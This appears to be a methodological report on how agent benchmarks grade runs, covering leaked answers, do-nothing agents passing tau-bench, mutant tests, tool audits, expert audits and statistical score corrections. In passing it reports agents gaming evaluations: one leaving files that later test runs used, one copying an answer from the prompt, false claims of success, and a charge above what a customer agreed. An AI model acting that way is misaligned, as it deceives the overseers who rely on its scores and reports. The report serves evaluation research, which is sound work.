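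They demonstrated both problems by replaying fixed tool calls without a model. A service acknowledged each write and applied it after 0, 25, 100 or 250 milliseconds. When the grader checked the state immediately, it recorded 50 successes in 200 trials, all of them in trials with no delay. It recorded 200 successes when it waited for the write to finish. When two runs shared the service, the first run's late write changed the second run's grade in 150 of 200 pairs. Separate storage, or a reset that the program verified, reduced this to zero.

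Casheekar and Tangirala chose the delays, so these counts do not show how often the problem occurs, but it can happen in practice. They cite a UK AI Security Institute report in which an agent left instructions and files that later test runs found and used. Pass^k assumes independent attempts, so it loses its usual meaning if one attempt can help or spoil another.

Public documents for six of the ten benchmarks reviewed do not explain what happens to unfinished operations. Tau-bench and ToolSandbox avoid the problem because each change finishes before the tool returns. If changes can arrive late, the grader should either wait for confirmation, cancel the operation and verify the cancellation, or record the result as unresolved.

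Messages need similar care, because resetting a database does not recall an email. A benchmark could include transfer notes in the state it grades, as ToolSandbox does with sent texts.

### Right answers from the wrong source

An agent that can search the web during a test may find the test's answers. Luo and Peng (2026), in *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, measured how much this could affect a score. They gave each model three versions of each of 135 questions that require facts from several Wikipedia passages. The first version had only the normal sources, the second added the correct answer to a source, and the third added a wrong answer in the same place.

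| Model | Normal sources | Correct answer added | Wrong answer added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.0% | 70.9% | 45.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 67.0% | 83.9% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.0% | 83.3% | 64.3% |

Scores were 19 to 26 points higher when the planted text gave the correct answer than when it gave the wrong one, so the models were using it. Part of that gap comes from wrong answers misleading the models, so the gain over normal sources, 11 to 18 points, better measures how much a leaked answer inflates a score.

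The leak also affected the comparison between models. The larger Qwen model led the smaller one by 5.0 points with normal sources and trailed it by 0.6 points when the correct answer was available. The 0.6-point gap is small enough to be chance, so the leak hid the larger model's lead but did not show that the smaller model was better. Because Luo and Peng planted the answers, their results do not show how often agents find leaked ones. The models are also small and old.

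In customer service, the corresponding check is whether the agent opened the record its decision depended on. The agent that never opened the Philadelphia reservation was guessing, even though its guess matched the reference.

### When the path should count

Grading only the outcome leaves agents free to find better routes than the designers imagined. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* advises developers, as Microsoft does, not to enforce a rigid sequence of tools on complex tasks. The airline loophole that Opus 4.5 found shows how a fixed test can penalize a capable agent. But Google also recommends checking that the steps were safe, and Anthropic says grading the transcript as well as the outcome is often useful.

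Path rules can be too strict. Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) describe AgentPex in *Willful Disobedience*. In this tool, language models extract rules from an agent's instructions and check runs against them. They applied it to 424 tau2-bench runs by three models. In one run, a customer with seven reservations asked the agent to find and cancel duplicate bookings. The agent cancelled the right two and received full reward, but AgentPex gave the run 85 out of 100.

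AgentPex flagged the agent for making subjective remarks, such as that the new itinerary "makes more sense". Four times, the agent had also written to the customer and called a tool in the same message. Both broke written instructions, but neither hurt the customer. AgentPex also marked the agent down for not looking up the reservations again after cancelling them, a step in the plan AgentPex had predicted. Sharma and colleagues defend this step because real tools can fail silently. That is a good reason to require it in a live system with unreliable tools, but the step adds nothing in a simulator whose changes are complete and correct when the tool returns.

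Outcome grading can be just as restrictive when it allows only one outcome. In another run from Cao and colleagues, GPT-5 correctly refused to cancel or change a customer's non-refundable ticket, then offered a new booking for $186. The customer accepted, and the run passed only because the simulated conversation ended before the agent could book it. The booking was allowed, but the grader would have failed the run because the booking would have changed the database.

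A reasonable test is to ask whether the path harmed someone or broke a stated rule:

| What happened | Harm | Stated rule broken | Sensible grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A call failed and the agent corrected it | No | No | Pass |
| The agent did not recheck a completed cancellation | No | No | Pass |
| The agent wrote to the customer and called a tool in one message | No | Yes | Pass, with the breach reported separately, unless the operator treats the rule as binding |
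| The agent charged $209 after the customer agreed to $69 | Yes, to the customer | Yes | Fail |
| The agent passed on a false claim of Gold status | Possible, to the airline | Not clearly | Fail |

Both questions are necessary. AgentPex extracted an instruction that forbids information that comes from neither the user nor the tools. The user claimed Gold status, so a literal check of that rule would allow the claim, although the agent had evidence that it was false. Conversely, an agent that changes a booking without proper authorization should fail even if the customer is pleased, because the next customer may not be pleased with such a change.

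The test does not settle how to grade Opus 4.5's use of the loophole, which broke no stated rule and harmed the airline only if the airline did not want customers to have that option.

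## Testing a grader before trusting it

Designers can test a grader by giving it attempts whose correct verdict they already know. A wrong verdict then points to a fault in the grader, the task or the simulated tools. It makes sense to run the cheapest tests first:

| What to test | Expected result | What an unexpected result reveals |
|---|---|---|
| An agent that does nothing | Fail | The grader rewards agents that haven't done the task |
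| The reference solution | Pass | The task or the grader is broken |
| Other valid solutions | Pass | The grader is stricter than the request |
| A correct solution with one deliberate fault | Fail | The grader doesn't check some condition |
| A single tool call | The records change as the tool reports | The tool doesn't do what it tells the agent |

### Agents that cannot have done the task

Zhu and colleagues compiled the Agentic Benchmark Checklist from good practice and known faults in existing benchmarks. One item asks designers to publish the score of a trivial agent, such as one that returns nothing. That agent passes 38% of tau-bench's airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks. In the tasks it passes, the agent should refuse the request, so the reference state is the same as the starting state. These tasks also don't require the agent's messages to contain any particular text, so an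 agent that returns nothing meets every condition.

The do-nothing agent passes 19 of the 50 airline tasks, so an agent that scored 50% might have passed the same 19 and only 6 of the other 31. An agent built on GPT-4o scored 35%, less than the do-nothing agent, but it could still be useful. It may have completed some bookings and wrongly granted some refunds. To see this, a reader would need separate scores for possible and impossible requests instead of a single average.

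Zhu and colleagues also tested an agent that outputs the whole database. It passes 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks. In a few tasks, the grader searches the reply for text copied from the database, so a reply with the whole database always contains it. In WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, some questions have no answer, and the judge model accepts an empty reply to them. Designers can fix such tasks by requiring the agent to say that it can't do what the user asked.

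Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks and found task validity faults in seven, outcome validity faults in seven, and reporting gaps in all ten. Nine of the ten reported no score for a trivial agent. The faults distorted scores in both directions. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics chips, overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points because its random inputs varied too little. OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, understated one agent's success in the browser by 28 points because websites had changed since the designers wrote the checks, which broke 13 of 46 browser tasks.

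The counts don't show how serious the faults were. MLE-bench, which tests machine learning engineering, is among the seven benchmarks with task-validity faults only because its prompt left out the versions of tools such as Python.

A benchmark can also do well on the checklist despite having bad tasks. Tau-bench scores 100 out of 100 for task validity and 50 for outcome validity on the checklist's website, *Establishing Best Practices for Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. The website counts the do-nothing passes against outcome validity, although the paper also uses them as an example of poor task validity. The reviewers accepted that every tau-bench task had a single correct final database and that the designers had verified it by hand. Amazon's review later found that this was false for many tasks.

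Automated audits now also search for graders that an agent can satisfy without doing the task.

### Replaying the reference solution and its alternatives

The reference solution is the designers' own way of doing the task. If it fails, either the task or the grader is broken, but how much a pass proves depends on where the checks came from. On tau-bench, a pass proves little, because the reference state comes from running the reference solution's own tool calls, so the solution would match it even if those calls broke the shop's policy.

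A replay is more informative when the checks don't come from the solution itself, as in *GameEngineBench*, by La, Jo and colleagues (2026). In each of its 110 tasks, an agent adds a missing feature to an existing video game project, and hidden tests check whether the feature behaves as the task describes. La and colleagues took the reference solutions from the projects' original code and graded each one twice. Of the 220 gradings, 218 passed at first. The other two failed because one test was sensitive to how busy the computer was, and they passed when repeated on an idle machine. A single replay under good conditions might not have exposed this weakness.

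La and colleagues also graded each unfinished starting project, which had to fail because the feature was missing. The same check on tau-bench would have flagged every task that an agent can pass by doing nothing.

Designers also need to try other valid solutions, because a passing reference solution shows only that one solution passes. In BIRD, a benchmark in which agents write database queries, one question asks for the name, independence year and surface area of the country with the smallest population. Zhu and colleagues give two reasonable queries for it. If several countries tie, one query returns all of them and the other returns just one. The grader compares the result with that of a single reference query, so in a tie it would fail one of these answers.

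The best way to find such cases is to have someone who hasn't seen the reference do the task. Designers can also vary a correct run, for example by choosing another acceptable option, swapping two independent steps, recovering from a failed call or rewording the reply. Run F in the kettle example is one such variation, and it showed that the grader needed a second reference state.

### Grading deliberately broken solutions

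In software engineering, a mutant is a correct program with one fault added deliberately. If a mutant passes, the grader has missed the fault. La and colleagues made 567 mutants from the reference solutions to 72 of their tasks, and the hidden tests rejected 550 of the mutants (97.0%).

For 13 of the 17 mutants that passed, the tests ran the faulty code, but no check or input distinguished it from the correct version. For example, one game should keep adding computer-controlled players during a match. La and colleagues changed the timer so that it added them only once. The test confirmed that the timer was running at the start of the match but never waited for a second wave of players. Three other mutants passed because no test exercised the faulty behaviour, and one because the tests couldn't reliably create the situation in which the fault mattered.

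The 97% is an upper bound for new faults, because La and colleagues had already used these mutants to find and repair weak tests. Agents may also make different mistakes from the ones that designers insert. La and colleagues therefore also calculated how 1,210 real submissions would have fared without the most thorough tests, which run a full game session. Another 209 would have passed, raising the pass rate from 23.5% to 40.7%. Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting would have moved from fourth place to second. The rise in the pass rate matters much more than this change of rank, because the original differences among the top four could be due to chance.

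Weak tests also inflated scores on SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark. An agent receives a report of a problem in a real Python project and writes a patch to fix it. The patch is accepted if the project's unit tests pass. The project's developers wrote those tests to check their own fix, so an incorrect patch can still pass.

In one task, a curve-fitting function had to handle missing data in two columns. The original test removed data from both columns in the same rows, so one agent's patch passed even though it produced an error when only one column had a gap. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had a language model write extra tests to find such cases. They reviewed the tests and patches by hand wherever an agent's patch behaved differently from the reference patch.

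They also found faults in the program that reads the test results. For example, it had read the comment "Tests altering of the primary key" as the name of a test. Stronger tests and a repaired program showed that 345 patches that had passed were wrong. The corrections changed 18 of 44 ranks on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark, and 11 of 45 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that professional developers had checked. Small changes in score were enough to change ranks. The leader on Verified, for instance, fell from 55.0% to 53.6%, which put it level with the runner-up.

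*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used mutants, which are altered versions of the reference patch, and found many more wrong patches. A language model first wrote tests for code that the reference patch affects but the existing tests never run. It then wrote the mutants, and three models voted on whether each one still behaved correctly. If a faulty mutant passed, the model added a test to reject it, and if a correct one failed, the model loosened the test responsible. The method cost about $5 for each task whose tests it strengthened.

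By the end of 2025, the top 30 agents had produced 11,041 patches that passed SWE-bench Verified. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place. All 30 agents changed rank, but the old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.82, so most strong agents stayed fairly near the top.

The tests from *UTBoost* rejected only 105 of the same 11,041 patches. A search may therefore find few false passes because it was weak rather than because the grader is good.

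Stronger tests can reject correct patches. Yu and colleagues inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks and found 53 tasks whose tests required details of the reference patch that a valid alternative might not share. They corrected these tests by hand before calculating the scores above. Without the new tests for those 53 tasks, the remaining tests would still reject 1,683 patches, or about 15%, so the finding that scores were inflated doesn't depend on the corrections.

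Some rejections are still debatable. In one task, 25 patches passed a database password to another program without converting it to text. The original test used a text password, and the new one also used a numeric one. The request, as Yu and colleagues summarize it, doesn't mention numeric passwords, so a maintainer might have accepted these patches. The 19.8% depends partly on how many unstated cases a good fix should handle.

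Harder tasks don't necessarily come with better tests. The best agent solved only 45.9% of the full SWE-bench Pro benchmark. When Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests for 150 of its tasks, scores on those tasks fell by an average of 16.5 points, slightly more than the 14.6-point drop on Verified.

Designers of customer service tasks can make mutants from a correct run. In the kettle task, they could leave out the return, send the refund to another card, change the customer's address or quote the wrong amount. They could also attach the right amount to the wrong item, an error that a search for "54.04" would miss.

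### Checking that the tools do what they report

A faulty tool can make a grader give the wrong verdict. In September 2026, Bellibatlu and colleagues published an audit of 34 tools in four benchmarks: 19 in tau2-bench, three in MedAgentBench, seven in AgentDojo (which tests agents' security), and five in MM-ToolSandbox (which tests agents that work with images).

The auditors checked MedAgentBench by reading its code. For the other three benchmarks, they turned each tool's description into a list of the conditions the tool requires and the changes it should make. A program then called the tool in a fresh environment and compared the records before and after. The audit confirmed seven tool defects and one evaluator property, which is a problem in how a grader reaches its verdict. In one of the defects, an AgentDojo agent can change a one-off payment to a recurring one but can't change it back,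 even though the tool reports that it has updated the payment in both cases.

Tau2-bench's telecom domain has a tool that adds mobile data to a customer's line. Its description requires the line to be active, but the code that should enforce this rule does not run. When Bellibatlu and colleagues called the tool on a suspended line, it added 40 GB, created an $80 bill and reported success.

Bellibatlu and colleagues then built 1,120 runs to test the grader. Each run followed a reference solution that adds data, but suspended the line beforehand and reactivated it afterwards. The tool's description forbids adding data to a suspended line, but the faulty tool allowed it, and the grader gave all 1,120 runs full reward. After they repaired the tool to block this action, the grader failed every run.

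These runs don't show how many published scores are wrong. They come from the full set of 2,285 generated telecom tasks, not just the 114 in the benchmark, and no reference solution adds data to a suspended line. No reference solution triggers the other tau2-bench defect either, where cancelling a flight reservation doesn't make its seats available again, so replaying the reference solutions would have missed both defects. How often real agents trigger them is unknown.

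MedAgentBench's tool reports writes without changing any record, which affects 150 of the benchmark's 300 tasks. The grader has no written record to check in these tasks, so it judges the write from the log of the agent's messages and tool calls. It uses only this log in 60 of the tasks and also reads some records in the other 90. The published success rates on these 150 tasks range from 0% to 71.3% across 12 models.

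These rates may be good enough for comparing how well models write requests. But an agent that checks the record afterwards won't find its change, and may waste time trying again. The designers could avoid this by having writes change the records and grading the result. If they don't, the tool should return a message that it has only checked the request.

The audit probably missed other defects. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested their program by inserting 51 defects into real tools. It detected 11 and missed 33, and the other seven tests ended in errors or gave no usable result. In 29 of the 33 misses, the list of conditions covered the defect but no test call revealed it, though some of these defects may have had no effect. The program also flagged two of five harmless behaviours that resembled defects. A tool that passes this audit may therefore still be faulty, and a person needs to check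 any tool that is flagged.

The seven defects in 34 tools also can't be used to estimate how common defects are, because Bellibatlu and colleagues included some tools they already knew to be faulty. Their only rate for a whole benchmark is for AgentDojo, where at least five of the 25 tools that change records don't match their descriptions. One of these five leaves a cancelled meeting in the calendar, although its description says the meeting will disappear. The program found this defect without anyone having suspected it, but it had found none of the original seven on its own. People found six of those by reading the code, and a simpler automatic scan found the other.

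Only particular calls would have revealed most of the missed defects, so designers who know a tool well can improve on the program by choosing the calls themselves. For each condition in the tool's description, they can make one call that meets it and one that breaks it, then check the records instead of relying on the tool's reply.

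## Measuring how often a grader disagrees with experts

A grader that catches every fault its designers insert can still misjudge real agents, which make mistakes the designers didn't think of. To measure how often this happens, people who understand the tasks have to judge a sample of real runs themselves. In an audit that Vaghasiya and colleagues published in July 2026, three experts reviewed 496 runs in full and settled their disagreements by adjudication. Their verdict differed from the benchmark's on 92 runs (18.5%).

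### An audit of 496 runs

The audit covered tau2-bench, BFCL, MCP-Atlas and LiveMCPBench. BFCL, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, tests whether a model calls functions correctly. MCP-Atlas and LiveMCPBench give agents large collections of tools built on the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. *LiveMCPBench* (2025) has 95 everyday tasks and uses a judge model as the grader because a task's circumstances can change over time.

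| Benchmark | Grader | Agent | Runs | Wrong verdicts | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tau2-bench, retail | Final database and checks on messages | Kimi K2.6 | 112 | 11 | 9.8% |
| MCP-Atlas | Judge model compares the answer with reference claims | MiniMax-M2.7 | 89 | 12 | 13.5% |
| BFCL v4 | Program matches function calls and simulator state | MiniMax-M2.7 | 200 | 40 | 20.0% |
| LiveMCPBench | Judge model assesses the run | MiniMax-M2.7 | 95 | 29 | 30.5% |

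The samples are large enough to show that the verdicts on LiveMCPBench were less reliable than those on tau2-bench. The plausible error rates are about 22% to 40% on LiveMCPBench and 6% to 17% on tau2-bench. But the audit used only one agent on each benchmark, and the same grader might make more or fewer errors with another agent.

The effect on a benchmark's score also depends on the direction of the errors. On tau2-bench, the grader wrongly failed eight runs and wrongly passed three, so the official score is five tasks, or 4.5 percentage points, too low. Vaghasiya and colleagues report the direction of errors only for tau2-bench, so the 29 errors on LiveMCPBench could make its score up to 30.5 points too high or too low, or they could nearly cancel out.

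The audit's examples of these errors are the correct $708 answer that failed and the transfer to a human that passed, both described earlier. The first failed because the answer key was wrong and the second passed because nobody had written the necessary condition, so a more careful database comparison would have fixed neither.

The $708 case involves flight reservations, which belong to tau2-bench's airline domain, but the audit labels all 112 tasks as retail. Either the sample mixes the two domains or the example came from outside the sample, so 9.8% is not a safe estimate for retail alone.

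Vaghasiya and colleagues examined 50 multi-turn BFCL tasks more closely. The grader failed 25 of these runs, 20 of them because the simulator's state did not match the reference. Some agents had left out a required action and deserved to fail. Others produced a state that differed from the reference only in punctuation or details irrelevant to the request, and some runs ended before the agent could correct an earlier mistake.

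The experts' verdicts have limits. The review took 89 hours, or an average of 10.8 minutes per run. If all three experts read every run, each spent less than four minutes on it on average. They also judged whether the agent achieved the user's goal, so an agent that skipped a required confirmation could count as successful. Stricter experts would probably have found more false passes.

### The same benchmark 23 times

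Vaghasiya and colleagues also ran LiveMCPBench 23 times with the same model and settings. The score ranged from 57.9% (55 of 95 tasks) to 76.8% (73 of 95), with a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points.

Some of this variation comes from the agent, which acts differently each time, and some from the grader. For each task, one model call lists the key points a successful run should meet, and a second call judges the run against them. The first call writes a new list every time, so the same behaviour can pass under one list and fail under the next. The benchmark includes human-written steps, but the grader uses them only if the first call fails. The grader's default judge, GPT-4.1 mini, is also weaker than the benchmark's recommended judge.

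Separating the two causes would require grading the same saved runs repeatedly, first with a fixed list of key points and then with new ones, which the experiment did not do. If every task independently had a 69.4% chance of passing each time, the standard deviation would be 4.7 points. Tasks that reliably pass or fail should make it smaller, yet the scores' total variation was about what it would be if no task were reliably easy or hard.

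If two agents each attempt the benchmark once, a gap of less than about 15 points could therefore be chance. Averaging five runs of each agent would lower this threshold to about 7 points. More runs would not remove a consistent bias in the judge, because it would affect every run.

### State checks first, then a judge

Vaghasiya and colleagues propose a replacement, Tool-Veritas, which covers sixteen domains, including banking, travel and file management. After each turn of the conversation, a program checks conditions on the state, such as whether a file exists or a calendar contains a new event. The run fails if any required condition is false. A judge model assesses only what cannot be checked from the state, such as whether the agent followed the policy or confirmed its actions clearly, and it cannot overturn a failed state check.

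When a tool call fails, the agent gets a limited chance to correct it before the turn ends. Tool-Veritas records success on the first attempt separately from success after a repair, so a developer can see how often the agent needed a second try without counting repaired calls as failures.

To test the grader, experts reviewed six models on 70 tasks each:

| Model | Passed by grader | Passed by experts | False failures | Sensitivity |
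|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66 | 66 | 0 | 100% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 62 | 66 | 4 | 93.9% |
| GLM-5 | 62 | 64 | 2 | 96.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 61 | 64 | 3 | 95.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58 | 64 | 6 | 90.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37 | 41 | 4 | 90.2% |
| All | 346 | 365 | 19 | 94.8% |

Sensitivity, the share of truly successful runs that the grader passes, is 346/365, or 94.8%. Specificity, the share of truly failed runs that the grader fails, is 55/55, or 100%.

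The specificity estimate is uncertain because it rests on only 55 failed runs. A grader that wrongly passed 5% of failed runs would still have about a 6% chance of getting all 55 right. Also, 29 of the 55 failures came from Llama-3.1-8B, a small, old model. A stronger agent may fail in subtler ways that the state checks miss.

The grader and the experts agreed on 401 of the 420 runs, or 95.5%, a higher rate than on any of the four audited benchmarks. Vaghasiya and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not controlled, because the tasks and models differ. They also tested a benchmark they had designed themselves. They promise to release the audit's data and the Tool-Veritas configurations, but the July paper contains no links to them, so outsiders could not yet check the verdicts.

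Even with this level of agreement, the grader changed the comparison between models. It put Sonnet 4.6 eight tasks ahead of GPT-4o-mini, whereas the experts put it only two ahead. It also scored MiniMax-M3 as tied with Sonnet, when the experts had it four tasks behind. With 19 errors spread over six models, chance could explain much of the difference in sensitivity, but that would not make the reported gaps match the experts' results.

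### Correcting a score for known errors

A team that knows its grader's sensitivity and specificity can estimate the true success rate from the observed one. Let *p* be the share of runs that truly succeed, *q* the share that the grader passes, *s* the sensitivity and *c* the specificity. The grader passes a share *s* of the successful runs and wrongly passes a share 1 − *c* of the failed ones, so

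q = s·p + (1 − c)(1 − p)

Multiplying this out gives q = (s + c − 1)p + (1 − c). Solving for *p* gives

p = (q + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator. It comes from medicine, where Rogan and Gladen pointed out that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of how many people have a disease (*Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, 1978). Lee, Zeng and colleagues apply the same correction to judge models (*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, 2025), and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in the same way. The algebra doesn't require a judge model, so the correction works for any grader that gives a pass or a fail.

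Suppose a grader with *s* = 0.98 and *c* = 0.80 passes 66.8% of an agent's runs. The estimate is

p = (0.668 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.98 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.468 / 0.78 = 0.60

In 1,000 runs, 600 would truly succeed, and the grader would pass 588 of them. It would also pass 80 of the 400 failures, for a total of 668 passes. The official score would be 66.8%, which is 6.8 percentage points above the true success rate of 60%.

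Lee and colleagues show that a grader's two kinds of error cancel out when an agent's true success rate *p* equals (1 − *c*)/(2 − *s* − *c*), which is 0.20/0.22, or about 91%, in this example. The grader overstates success rates below that level and understates those above it. It also multiplies the differences between agents by *s* + *c* − 1, here 0.78, so a true lead of 10 points appears as 7.8.

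An audit has to include both passed and failed runs to estimate *s* and *c*. Reviewing only the failed runs may reveal bugs, but it can't uncover false passes. If a team reviews a larger share of the failed runs than of the passed ones, it has to weight its results to correct for this. It also has to count how many runs the experts passed and how many they failed. Without those totals, the eight false failures and three false passes on tau2-bench are enough to correct the score for those 112 runs, but not to calculate *s* or *c*.

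### When the correction fails

The correction is unreliable when the audit is small, because *s* and *c* are themselves estimates. Lee and colleagues include their uncertainty in the variance of the result, which is approximately

Var(p) = [q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² · c(1 − c)/m₀ + p² · s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s + c − 1)²

*n* is the number of graded runs, m₀ is the number of truly failed runs in the audit, and m₁ is the number of truly successful ones. Lee and colleagues also adjust slightly for small samples.

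Suppose the score of 66.8% came from 500 runs, and *s* and *c* came from a separate audit of 100 runs, 40 of them failures. The corrected estimate is then 60%, plus or minus 8.7 points. The uncorrected score has a margin of only 4.1 points, but its range does not include the true rate of 60%. More than half of the variance in the corrected estimate comes from measuring specificity on only 40 failures.

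If the 100 audited runs came from the same agent, the experts' verdicts on them would already give an estimate with a margin of 9.6 points, and the other 500 runs would hardly narrow it. Lee and colleagues found a similar limit with Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. None of the seven judge models they examined was accurate enough to give a corrected estimate with lower variance than an estimate from the human labels alone.

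Reducing the margin in this example to 5 points would take an audit of about 190 runs, even if the number of graded runs were unlimited. Lee and colleagues give a similar figure, about 200, for an interval less than 10 points wide, using a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%. But the judge in their example passes 30% of answers, which corresponds to a true success rate of zero. Their interval is unusually narrow because it cannot extend below zero, so an agent that succeeds about half the time would need a larger audit.

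A low score can produce an impossible, negative estimate. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) notes that this happens with medical tests whenever the observed rate is below the false-positive rate. If the grader with a specificity of 0.80 passed only 15% of an agent's runs, the formula would give about −6%. In that case, either the small sample is misleading or the specificity estimate does not fit this agent.

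The denominator, *s* + *c* − 1, is Youden's *J*. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that passes failed runs as often as successful ones. When *J* is close to 0, a small error in any of the inputs becomes a large error in *p*.

A larger audit will not help if the grader treats agents differently. The correction assumes that *s* and *c* are the same for every agent, and the Tool-Veritas figures show what can happen otherwise. With the overall sensitivity of 94.8% and a specificity of 100%, the formula reduces to *p* = *q*/*s*:

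| Model | Grader's score | Corrected score | Experts' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.3% | 99.5% | 94.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 87.4% | 91.4% |
| Gap | 11.4 points | 12.1 points | 2.9 points |

The correction improves GPT-4o-mini's score but spoils Sonnet's, which was already right, and the gap between them becomes slightly more wrong.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a case in which the error reversed the ranking. On biology questions from the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 12B was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same *s* and *c* widened that deficit to 33 points (interval 19 to 49). The judge's *J* was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's.

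Estimating *s* and *c* separately for each model removed the confident error, but the new interval, from 64 points behind to 53 ahead, was too wide to be useful. A judge with a *J* of 0.09 is close to guessing, and a sound database check should do much better, so an agent benchmark is unlikely to produce an error this large. A smaller error can still matter when two agents have similar accuracies. On mathematics questions, the two models were only 0.3 points apart and the judge's *J* did not clearly differ between them, but the shared correction still put the wrong model 8.9 points ahead.

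Fiedler had better results with a method called PPI++, which starts with the experts' verdicts and uses the grader only to adjust them:

p = h̄ + λ(q − q_audit)

Here h̄ is the share of audited runs that the experts passed, and q_audit is the share of the same runs that the grader passed. The weight λ approaches zero as the grader gets worse, so a poor grader has little influence. In the biology example, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8. PPI++ also requires an audit of every agent. The Rogan–Gladen correction can reuse one audit if the grader's errors are the same for all agents, but checking that condition requires some expert verdicts on each agent anyway.

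### Re-running the grader

Expert review is expensive, so teams may first want to check whether the recorded verdicts can be reproduced. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, published in October, re-ran benchmarks' own grading code on the outputs that agents had saved. They tested five agents on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks, and five on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work on the command line. Adding up the results for the tasks that could be graded again gives these totals:

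| Benchmark | Recorded passes that failed on re-grading | Recorded failures that passed on re-grading |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | 36 of 102 (35%) | 8 of 216 (4%) |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 16 of 172 (9%) | 0 of 148 |

The table leaves out partial scores on Agents' Last Exam. Sediqin and colleagues count these as contradictions too, because they accept only a complete pass, but a partial score that is the same the second time is not a grading error.

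On Agents' Last Exam, the share of passes that failed on re-grading ranged from 2 of 15 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 8 of 18 for Gemini 3.6 Flash. The samples are small, but the difference is another reason not to assume that errors are equally common for every agent.

Re-running the grader five times on the same output always gave the same verdict, so the contradictions must come from a difference between the original grading and the re-run, such as a missing file or a changed environment. In each case at least one verdict is wrong, but the 35% is not a false-pass rate because the re-run does not show which one, and no expert decided between them.

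A re-run also repeats any fault in the grader. In one medical task, GPT-5.6 Sol received full marks and re-grading confirmed the pass, but the agent had copied the answer from the prompt instead of computing it as the task required. The grader missed this because it checked only the answer, but an expert reading the run could have noticed it.

Sediqin and colleagues therefore added three checks. They looked for evidence that the agent had computed its answer, tested whether its claim of success was true, and repeated each task five times to see whether the scores stayed in the same band. Only 19 of 84 recorded passes on Agents' Last Exam (22.6%) and 76 of 180 on Terminal-Bench (42.2%) met all four conditions.

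These shares do not measure the grader's accuracy either. An agent that succeeds in three of five attempts fails the stability check even if the grader grades every attempt correctly. Of the 180 Terminal-Bench passes, 68 failed that check. The check can also be too lenient, because it compares the repeats only with each other. One of the 19 trusted passes on Agents' Last Exam had a recorded score of 1, but all five repeats scored 0.

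Re-grading is most useful for deciding which runs experts should read first, because every verdict it contradicts needs explaining. To estimate sensitivity and specificity, experts also need to read a random sample of the remaining runs, including those where both gradings agreed.

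## What happens when differently graded scores are averaged

An average of several scores depends on the weight each one gets, and grader errors can change those weights. Agents X and Y in the examples below are invented, and their success rates differ between examples.

### Weighting by task or by domain

Suppose both agents attempt every tau2-bench task once, and no grader makes a mistake. The benchmark has 115 retail, 50 airline and 114 telecom tasks:

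| Agent | Retail | Airline | Telecom | Average over tasks | Average over domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80% | 50% | 40% | 58.3% | 56.7% |
| Y | 60% | 60% | 55% | 58.0% | 58.3% |

X leads if every task counts equally, because retail then makes up 41% of the total and X is 20 points better there. If every domain counts equally, retail's share falls to 33%, airline's rises from 18% to 33%, and Y leads. Both averages are correct, but the average over tasks estimates success on this particular collection, while the average over domains estimates success for a company that gets equal numbers of all three kinds of request.

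*What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) calculates how far the weights have to move before a lead disappears. X loses its lead if only 0.9 percentage points of weight move from retail to telecom, which is about three tasks out of 279.

Papers average tau2-bench scores in two ways. *Terrarium* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which trains assistants in simulated apps, weights every task equally, while *MAD-OPD* (2026), a paper on training models through debate, averages the three domain scores. Switching to the domain average changes the scores of the eleven models compared in *Terrarium* by at most 1.9 points and leaves their order the same. Huang found a similar maximum change of 2.2 points for four other agents, whose scores were too close in all six pairwise comparisons to tell which agent was better.

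The weights matter more on SWE-bench Verified, because its 500 tasks are unevenly spread across 12 code repositories. Giving every repository the same weight changes scores by up to 12 points. One submission solved 79.2% of the tasks and another 78.8%, but with repositories weighted equally they scored 76.8% and 78.0%. The uncertainty in both reweighted scores is much larger than the gap between them, so this reversal doesn't show which submission is better.

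An average also depends on which attempts and domains it counts. *MAD-OPD* excludes attempts that crashed, including crashes caused by an agent's malformed tool calls, as long as at least 90% of attempts ran normally. Under this rule, an agent that passed 50 of 100 attempts and crashed on 10 would score 55.6% instead of 50%. Some agents also skip whole domains. Of the 44 tau2-bench submissions that Huang examined, 34 included retail but only 18 included banking. If each agent's average covers only the domains it attempted, an agent can raise its average by skipping a hard one.

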